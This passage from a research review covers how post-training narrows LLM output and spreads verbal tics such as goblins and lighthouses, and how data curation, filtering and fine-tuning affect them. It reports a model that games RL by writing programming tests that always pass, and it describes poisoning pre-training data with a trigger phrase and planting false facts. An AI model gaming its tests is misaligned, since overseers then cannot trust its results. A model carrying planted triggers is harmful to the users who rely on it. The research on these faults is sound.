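When answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their old probabilities to the power γ. If γ is 4, an answer that was 1.5 times as likely as another becomes about five times as likely. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that training builds it into the weights. It matters most for requests like "tell me a joke", where many answers are about equally good and the model favors the most typical ones.

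The evidence is stronger for the direction of the bias than for its size. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, but the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer, so these numbers don't give γ for a real model. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a sensible preference for plain writing. If the bias is real, collecting more ratings won't remove it, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, because a reward model that captures raters' preferences perfectly also captures their liking for conventional answers.

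Variety also falls during SFT, before preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, as 100% minus the average similarity between poems. The pre-trained model scored 45.4%. With a plain request for a poem, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. More than two-thirds of the loss came from SFT, which uses no ratings. SFT also teaches the model to follow the request, so some of the lost variety may have been irrelevant to it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow output. Some models start out more varied than the target text, and SFT can lower or raise a model's diversity towards the target. Its effect on variety therefore depends largely on the choice of example answers.

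### Asking for a distribution instead of an answer

Post-training can narrow a model's choices so far that ordinary sampling settings barely help. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even choice among options, more than 94% of separate calls returned the same one. On some prompts, the preferred option's logit was more than 14 above the alternative's. A gap of 14 gives odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 to one at a temperature of 2.

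These models could describe a distribution that they could not sample from, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that uses this ability. Their prompt asks for five possible responses, each with a numerical probability, sampled at random from the full distribution or from responses with a probability below 0.10. They reason that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, whereas a request for a distribution of jokes produces a typical distribution, which contains several different jokes. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states this way, its probabilities closely followed how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open pre-training corpus. Direct requests kept returning California and Texas.

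Another stock name, Elara, appears in one of their examples. When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model opened all three of its stories with "Elara vanished" and a cold side of the bed. With the new prompt, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a disc jockey collapsing mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the measured diversity of direct requests. On the Tulu model, it kept diversity at around 30% through every stage of post-training. After DPO, this was 66.8% of the pre-trained model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. The method needs no access to weights or logits, but it makes the model write several answers when the user may want only one. The standard prompt also lowered quality, especially in smaller models. Variants that added a reasoning step or spread the request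 over several turns raised quality in larger models.

It is less clear that the probabilities do the work. In the same study, people rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list achieved nearly the whole gain for jokes but almost none of it for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the plain list with Verbalized Sampling on simple questions with many valid answers and found the plain list as good or better. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain list covered 92.8% of the valid answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Listing facts is a different task from writing fiction,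 so both results could hold. Even so, the simpler explanation for much of the benefit is that a model avoids repeating its earlier answers when they are in its context.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also compared the prompt with fine-tuning by simulating people deciding how much to give to the charity Save the Children. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 739 real conversations in which one person urged another to donate, using the replies of the person being persuaded. GPT-4.1, with the prompt and no retraining, matched the fine-tuned model in reproducing the spread of human donations, but it wrote in a more complex style than either the fine-tuned model or the people. The trial shows that a prompt can recover a realistic range of behaviour, but it doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model, because GPT-4.1 is also more capable than Llama 3.1 8B.

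### Where the lighthouses came from

A preference for typical answers makes common choices more common. It is a much weaker explanation for why a rare name like Elias becomes common, unless the name was already likely in that context. Hamilton and Mimno tried to find where the name came from.

Researchers sent five near-identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each to each of four models: a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, nearly twice the share for "Elias". Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

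The pooled figures make the models look more alike than they are. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's output, at 10,752 uses per million words, compared with 9 for Claude. Mara appears mainly in GPT's output, at 10,718 per million compared with 0.5 for Gemini, and Elara mainly in OLMo's. All four models use the lighthouse.

Only OLMo's training data can be inspected, so the fairest comparison is between that data and the stories OLMo writes. The table gives occurrences per million words.

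| | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo's pre-training data | Stories in OLMo's post-training data | OLMo's output | Output of all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |

The name "Elias" is about 13 times as common in post-training stories as in the fiction in the pre-training data, and 17 times as common in OLMo's output as in the post-training stories. "Elara" is 61 times as common in the output as in the post-training stories. Lighthouses are only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in the pre-training fiction, so nearly all of their rise, a factor of 194, comes between the post-training data and the output.

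Hamilton and Mimno then measured how often the 11 words appeared in stories from each stage of post-training. At least one appeared in 3.0% of the 68,674 stories in the SFT data, 8.0% of the 6,876 in the DPO data and 10.9% of the 3,408 in the RL data. The share also varied by source. Most of the stories were derived from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of these contained any of the words. The share was 20.4% in one set of exercises on following several instructions at once.

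This pattern fits the tilting formula, because the words are more concentrated in the stages that compare or score answers, and those stages can multiply a small share into a large one. But Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories that contained the words, so the cause is inferred from where the words occur. In the DPO data, they counted words only in the accepted answers. If lighthouses were equally common in the rejected ones, DPO would have done little to increase their use directly.

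Averaging over all the post-training stories may also understate the data's influence. Many of those stories answer detailed requests for fan fiction about Japanese animation, video games or American cartoons, which are mostly unlike a bare "Write a story". The relevant rate is how often lighthouses appear in answers to similarly bare requests, which the study did not measure. It did find the lighthouse stories particularly concentrated among generic fiction, so the rate for bare requests may be well above the average.

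Hamilton and Mimno conjecture, as a question for future work, that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and leaves harmless tales about lighthouse keepers as the safe choice. The 11 words appear in 3.9% of the post-training stories. For that share to reach 88% only because other stories dropped out, avoidance would have to eliminate more than 95% of the whole collection. Less avoidance would be needed if training also rewarded gentle stories, or if the words started at a higher rate for bare requests.

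### How the goblins spread

Unlike Hamilton and Mimno, OpenAI had access to the reward itself. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff were checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked staff to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI published these relative increases without the underlying rates, and was not alarmed by them at the time.

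Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found that they were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. Hidden instructions for this personality, named "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful and wise mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

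A playful instruction could have caused this by itself, but mentions had also been rising from one model to the next, which pointed to training. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI has not published the size of the advantage, so the formula can't predict how far the words should have risen, but it does show why a modest advantage could have been enough.

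That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though they started at a lower rate in ordinary conversations.

OpenAI describes a loop that could strengthen this. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers contain the word "goblin", so the model starts using it more often. When developers reuse those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns the word again as part of ordinary good writing. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

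The search found recycled examples mentioning goblins in the training data, but it does not show how much they contributed to the habit, because OpenAI did not report comparing models trained with and without them. The effect of rewarding one personality could also have spread through the shared weights without any recycling.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of spread under controlled conditions, with OpenAI's goblins as one of its four cases. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers that always included the word "goblin", with the same system prompt before every example. They then tested the models with other system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others. For Llama the figures were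 60.1% and 50.5%.

How far a habit spread depended on the training prompt. Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no special prompt. The more similar the two were, the more widely the trained behaviour tended to spread. Across all four behaviours, the average correlation between the difference in activity and how little the behaviour spread was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They conclude that models have a default persona that influences all the others, so training that changes the default changes every persona.

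One of their prompts described a playful mentor, much as the Nerdy prompt did. The habit of mentioning goblins, when learned under this prompt, was mostly limited to it. The rate of goblin mentions was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the OpenAI explanation, in which rewarding one playful personality is enough to spread the habit to every conversation.

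When a model first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, later goblin training under other prompts left a gap of 4.8 points instead of 63.5. OpenAI's loop could have had a similar effect, since recycled answers would teach the word to the default assistant. But the comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues used small models and examples that showed the habit explicitly, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward that only tended to favour it.

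Outsiders could easily have missed the habit. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong forum post, describes about an hour of attempts to bring goblins out of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" in all ten runs. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced one goblin in ten runs with GPT-5, one in ten with GPT-5.1 and none with the later models. The post presents these results as evidence against reward training as the cause.

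OpenAI's audit suggests the opposite, and the test was too small to settle the matter. A word that appears in 1% of answers has about a 90% chance of not appearing in any of ten runs. The prompts also asked about creatures directly, whereas the habit was to use creatures as metaphors for other things. A reader who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour commented that goblins and tiny hats appeared in every other turn of one conversation.

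### The repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. In training, it removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out examples that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still had the habit when it was released. When employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins, the company added an instruction to the hidden prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a short command that removes the instruction for users who like the goblins.

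| Repair | Where it acts | Published effect on creature words |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | Running system | Fewer in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Remove the reward that favoured them | Training signal of later models | None |
| Filter examples that contain them | Training data of later models | None |
| Tell GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid them | Running system | None |

Retiring the Nerdy personality is the only repair with a visible result. It changed the running system by removing a prompt and left the weights alone, so it could reduce mentions of "goblin" only by removing the setting where they were most frequent. If the conversations that had used Nerdy then resembled all the others, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. The remaining third came from conversations that had never used the personality.

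GPT-5.5 shows the limit of that repair, because it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Its training, through the reward, the recycled examples or both, had made mentions of goblins part of its ordinary style.

This is a good argument for correcting the training, where OpenAI found the fault, but weaker evidence that the correction works. OpenAI published no trial that removed the reward but kept the examples, or filtered the examples but kept the reward. It also published no figures comparing GPT-5.5 with and without the instruction. The instruction was the only one of these repairs that could be applied to GPT-5.5 without more training, but how well a model obeys an instruction not to mention something is a separate question.

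Training may offer a less blunt remedy than deleting every mention of goblins. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that applies the KL measure only to the default persona. While the model learns to say "goblin" under one prompt, the penalty keeps its answers under no special prompt close to those of the starting model. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% in Llama, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. Mixing the starting model's default answers into the training data worked about as well. A developer could use either method to keep a playful personality without spreading its verbal tics to the model's other answers.

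Zhao and colleagues did not test the default-persona penalty on goblins learned through reinforcement learning (RL), but they did test it on another fault learned that way, in which a model cheats on programming problems by writing a test that always passes. Ordinary RL raised Qwen's accuracy from 38.0% to 45.4% under the training prompt, but the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers. The usual general drift penalty stopped the cheating but limited accuracy to 40.7%. The default-persona penalty cut cheating to 0.2% and kept accuracy at 44.2%. Limiting drift everywhere, as a higher β does, suppresses useful changes along with unwanted ones.

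The rate of creature words in models trained after OpenAI found the cause would be a natural test of its training repairs, but the company does not appear to have published that rate for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. Other habits persisted after the goblin episode. GPT-6 Astra tends to repeat phrases from one session to the next, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, and OpenAI recommends suppressing them with a prompt that lists phrases to avoid, including "delve into", "it's worth noting" and invented compounds such as "exact-head checks".

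## What curating the training data removes and misses

OpenAI has not published how well its filter for creature words worked, but other researchers have measured the effects of deleting duplicate text, reducing repetition, filtering out words or whole examples, rewriting documents and auditing preference pairs. Most of them measured copying, loops or general ability, so there is less evidence about habits.

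### Duplicate text

Text collected from the web contains many duplicates. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, even though C4's makers had already removed identical paragraphs.

Lee and colleagues built two tools to remove duplicate text from training data. The passage tool finds runs of 50 or more tokens that occur in more than one document and deletes the extra copies. The document tool deletes near-copies of whole documents, such as flight advertisements that differ only in dates and place names. On C4, the passage tool cut 7.2% of the tokens and the document tool cut 3.0% of the documents.

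They then trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version, and had each write 100,000 texts without a prompt. In the first model's output, 1.9% of tokens belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. Training on the cleaned versions reduced this to 0.19% and 0.14%. Deduplication did not generally make the models worse at predicting new text, and the passage tool improved the model's predictions on Wikipedia articles.

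This tenfold reduction is in verbatim copying, which is a different fault from a habit such as overusing the name "Elara". Neither tool would reduce that habit, because a name that occurs in thousands of different sentences never produces a 50-token match. Deduplication could help with a habit that comes from boilerplate. Lee and colleagues point out that duplicates bias a model towards certain kinds of text and can make its output less varied, but they did not measure variety.

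They also did not study the harm deduplication might do. Some copying is correct, as when a model quotes a public figure. Attributions often recur across documents, so deleting repeated passages may leave a model with the content but not its source. The cleaning was also incomplete. When given the opening of a duplicated document, models trained on the cleaned data still copied the rest more often than they did for a unique document. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that this happened because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text has to miss some near-copies.

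### Repetition and loops

Repetition within a single document has a more direct link to one of the faults, the loop. Li, Lan and colleagues, in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, a paper from the 2023 NeurIPS conference, measured it as

rep-2 = 1 − (distinct pairs of adjacent words / all pairs of adjacent words).

Li and colleagues measured repetition as the share of adjacent word pairs that repeat an earlier pair. "To be or not to be" scores 20%, because one of its five pairs is a repeat. They sorted each of five text collections by this score, divided each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

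To test whether the repetition was the cause, they trained models with their method, repetition dropout. A language model predicts each word by attending to earlier ones, and repetition dropout randomly blocks attention to word sequences that occur more than once in a passage, here with a probability of 0.6. The text stays in the training set, but the model can no longer rely on the repeated words for its predictions. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen words. The table gives the rep-2 score of the models' output.

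| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words blocked | Repeated words blocked | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Legal texts | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

The control makes this good evidence that models learn to loop partly from ordinary repetition. But the models also became worse at predicting real text. Their perplexity on the Wikipedia articles, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, rose from 22.0 to 28.3. Much human repetition is useful. For example, an article on army uniforms will say several times how many rows of buttons a general wore, and a model that cannot use the earlier mentions predicts the later ones less well. Deleting all repetitive passages from the training data would probably take away some of the same ability.

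The choice of fine-tuning data had a large effect too. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a rep-2 score of 47.8% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a rep-2 score of 5.5%, reduced this to 15.1%. Fine-tuning instead on a set built from Wikipedia articles, with a score of 10.3%, raised it to 54.1%. The two sets also differ in subject and style, so repetition in the data may not explain the whole gap. The model scores all come from text generated by always choosing the most probable next token, which makes loops much more common than ordinary sampling does.

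### Filtering and rewriting

A filter needs a rule for what to remove, either a list of words or a classifier that scores text for the unwanted trait. Researchers working with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, compared filtering with three other repairs in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026).

In their first test, they deliberately trained Llama 3.1 8B to mention goblins, so that they knew exactly where the habit came from. They rewrote 5% of the answers in the SFT data to include goblins. For 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they created pairs in which the preferred answer mentioned goblins and the rejected one did not. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions.

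They then repeated the preference training with each repair in turn:

- Token filtering uses a classifier to find the tokens that express the trait and leaves them out of training.
- Reward shaping keeps the data but subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to how strongly an answer shows the trait.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for goblins to the training prompts, so that the model can attribute the goblins to the request. Developers drop the request after training.
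- Activation steering pushes the model's internal activity towards goblins during training, which leaves the weights less to learn.

All four made goblins much rarer, some more than others. Token filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness and formality, which do not depend on particular words.

A second test used faults that the researchers had not planted. Preference training on Dolci, the open dataset behind the OLMo 3 models, made Llama use more bold type, dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. Token filtering and reward shaping were best at returning these to their earlier rates, generally with little loss of accuracy. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, because many of the classifiers detected formatting in general. A developer who filters out bold type may therefore lose useful tables. More specific classifiers had fewer side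 effects but removed less of their target.

Rewriting changes the text instead of deleting it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that pre-training with rephrased copies of documents was as effective as having 1.48 times as much data, and raised average benchmark accuracy by 5%. These gains in prediction and ability don't show how rewriting affects a model's habits. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it has habits of its own. The goblin test shows that a small amount of rewritten text is enough to pass one on. Rewriting may also leave old habits in place, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could identify which chatbot had written an answer almost as well after the answer was paraphrased.

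### Tracing a habit to its data

Curators have to find the source of a habit before they can remove it. If the corpus is open, they can search it for the recurring word, as Hamilton and Mimno did for "Elias". A search shows where the word occurs but not which occurrences taught the model to use it.

Researchers can address the second question by estimating a training example's influence, which is how much the model would have changed if training had left that example out. Retraining once for every document would take far too much computation, so they usually approximate influence from how each example changes the weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) made such estimates throughout pre-training. In every model size but one, the average contribution was highest in the middle stage, and the subject areas that contributed most differed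 between sizes. If that holds generally, a text's effect depends partly on when it appears in training, which a word count does not measure.

Goodfire developed a method for tracing a behaviour change from preference training back to the data. It compares a model just before and just after DPO to find prompts that the two versions answer differently. It uses the model's internal activity on those answers to compute a vector that represents the change, then uses the vector to find the associated training pairs. The method can only be applied after training, once someone has noticed the change.

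### Inspecting preference pairs before training

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026 alongside the paper by Bhalla and colleagues, tries to predict the change before training. Its main test used the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci.

The method passes both answers in a pair through the model that developers are about to train. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into about 65,000 features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request or discussing scripture. The researchers grouped features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters. For each pair of answers *i* and each cluster *m*, they calculated

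u(i, m) = (features active only in the preferred answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the cluster.

If a cluster has ten features, with four active only in the preferred answer and one only in the rejected answer, u is 0.3. They also sorted the pairs into 512 groups according to what the answers were about, ignoring which answer was preferred. The predicted effect of a group *k* on a concept *m* is

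Δ(k, m) = average u inside the group − average u outside it.

Subtracting the outside average matters because preferred answers may be longer across the whole dataset, and longer answers activate more features of every kind. If a group averages 0.3 and the rest of the data averages 0.1, Δ is 0.2, so the method predicts that training will make the model express that concept more on that subject.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the training and compared the results with the predictions. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt accounted for 58%. These are strong results, but the test prompts came from Dolci itself, and the researchers used the same features for both prediction and measurement. Separate tests of a few behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, did confirm the predicted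 direction.

The method also turned up faults that few people would have thought to test for. In one group of prompts, users asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers contained the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. After preference training, the model readily wrote such stories. Goodfire could trace faults like this to individual examples because Ai2 (2026), the research organisation that built Dolci, publishes every pair.

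Another group led the model to hallucinate web links. When people asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more links than before, and a manual check found that nearly all were invented. It had learned to write answers that look helpful, but not to find real pages.

Whether the repair improved models depended on the fault. Apart from the planted goblins, the clearest success was with safeguards. Preference training had made models more willing to help with harmful requests, and Goodfire says that training on the debugged dataset improved both safety and performance. Inspecting the data located the fault, but the paper attributes most of the improvement to reward shaping, which changes the training signal. Reward shaping was the only repair that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it worked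 in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Filtering could stop a model from learning the fault but could not strengthen the safeguard further.

The repairs were less effective against faults tied to particular kinds of prompt. Even the best repair removed only some of the invented links. It also reduced this kind of fan fiction, flattery in answers to nonsensical physics questions, and the model's ability to recognise which benchmark a question came from, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

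The fan fiction case shows how a filter can fail. Bhalla and colleagues used text patterns to remove the relevant examples from the preference data, but training still increased the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier SFT data. They suggest that the model had already learned the behaviour from those examples, and that other fan fiction in the preference data then strengthened it by association.

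### Traits that a word filter cannot find

A filter can also fail when no example mentions the trait at all. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "student" model picks up a preference from a "teacher" model's unrelated output. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, re-examined the effect using this procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as wolves.
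2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about wolves.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 different questions 100 times each.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers with its usual system prompt, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

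The effect was fragile, however. When the researchers trained the student with its usual system prompt but tested it without one, wolves appeared in at most 13.1% of answers. The effect also depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Transfer was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA.

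*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found otherwise, producing the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The paper also tested whether teacher and student must start from the same base model, as earlier work had suggested. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the typical gain when it did.

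| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

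Sharing a base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but without it the effect is usually small.

Much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears, so a person reading any one list would see nothing to remove. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched its frequencies but had no connection to the prompt or to each other. These lists still transferred 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the originals in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% as much in OLMo.

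This matters when developers reuse a model's answers as training examples, as OpenAI did. If they delete every answer that mentions goblins, the remaining answers still come from a model that tends to mention them. The number-list experiments don't show how much of a verbal habit would survive this filtering. But Tang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering.

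In a related experiment, closer to how companies train small models from large ones, the student writes its own text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues excluded 43 animal-name tokens from this training, which greatly reduced the transfer of a preference for bears but did not eliminate it.

### How few documents are enough

Filters also miss some of the text they target, and a small remainder may be enough to teach a behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic and two British institutes planted documents in pre-training data to make models write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) notes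 that the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The result may not carry over to habits, or even to more complex planted behaviours. Most habits and false statements compete with many alternatives in the corpus, while gibberish after one special phrase competes with very few. In the experiments on knowledge overshadowing, the balance between competing facts mattered. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact by further training typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and that using more documents helped with less plausible facts.

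Still, both results suggest judging a filter by how many documents it misses as well as by the share it removes. If 40,000 documents repeat a false claim and a filter catches 99% of them, 400 remain. That would be enough for a model to learn the gibberish behaviour but probably not a typical false fact.

### What filtering costs

Stricter filters leave fewer bad documents but remove more good ones. Deleting every pre-training document that contains "lighthouse" would take out novels, travel guides and maritime history, even though the only problem is that models overuse the word. Similarly, a filter that removed every answer with a link, to stop the invented links that Bhalla and colleagues describe, would also remove answers that link to real sources. Filtering only the post-training examples is safer, because the model will already have learned ordinary uses of "lighthouse" in pre-training.

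How much training must be repeated depends on where the fault entered. If it came from the preference data, only preference training and any later stages need repeating. If it came from the SFT data, retraining starts a stage earlier, and if it came from the pre-training corpus, the model may have to be retrained from scratch. People keep using the faulty model until the retrained one is ready, as they did with GPT-5.5 and its goblins.

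Predicting the effects of data could avoid some failed training runs, but inspecting the data also takes compute. Bhalla and colleagues had to train a sparse autoencoder on 750 million tokens of text before they could examine Dolci.

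## When fine-tuning reduces false statements and when it adds them

Fine-tuning can make a model produce more false statements even if a developer filters out every false example, because training on true facts can cause errors too. Several researchers had suspected this, because a model trained to give answers it has no way of knowing might learn to answer confidently whether it knows or not. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

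### When new facts cause errors about old ones

The researchers first had to find out which questions their model could already answer. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model without post-training, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They put each question to the model in ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of these 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown, as they did for 36% of the questions.

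They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size, changing only the share of unknown facts, and tested them on facts that were not in any of the sets. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped at its best point, after five to ten passes through the data, and 38.8% after 50 passes.

Training time mattered because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and deleting the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the unknown facts did clear harm. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern as

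accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning an unknown half therefore costs 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%. The damage was worst when every training fact was unknown. After 50 such passes, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that it had reliably got right before fine-tuning.

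Developers can avoid most of this by stopping training early or by removing unknown facts from the training set. But keeping only the facts a model is surest of is too strict. Training on facts that the model got right in some prompts and wrong in others gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Sorting the facts also takes a lot of compute. Gekhman and colleagues ran the model more than 15 million times to label their dataset, and their method works only for questions with short answers.

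### Why similar names interfere

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) examines three possible reasons why fine-tuning on unknown facts leads to hallucinations. The training might teach the model a general habit of answering without knowing, the new facts might use up limited storage, or they might disturb old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

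To separate these explanations, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, which countries made-up places were in. Some places had lifelike names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knew neither kind beforehand and learned both perfectly. Learning a million lifelike names lowered its accuracy on real facts by 39 points from its peak, while identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points, however many it learned. A habit of answering or a shortage of storage should have done similar damage in both cases.

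They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two fragments of a lifelike name with fragments of an identifier. The table shows the results for 10,000 places of each kind. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the made-up places and real cities, measured before fine-tuning.

| Made-up names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real facts (points) |
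|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Lifelike | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which every subject has a vector k and every answer has a vector u. One training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer y for an old subject by

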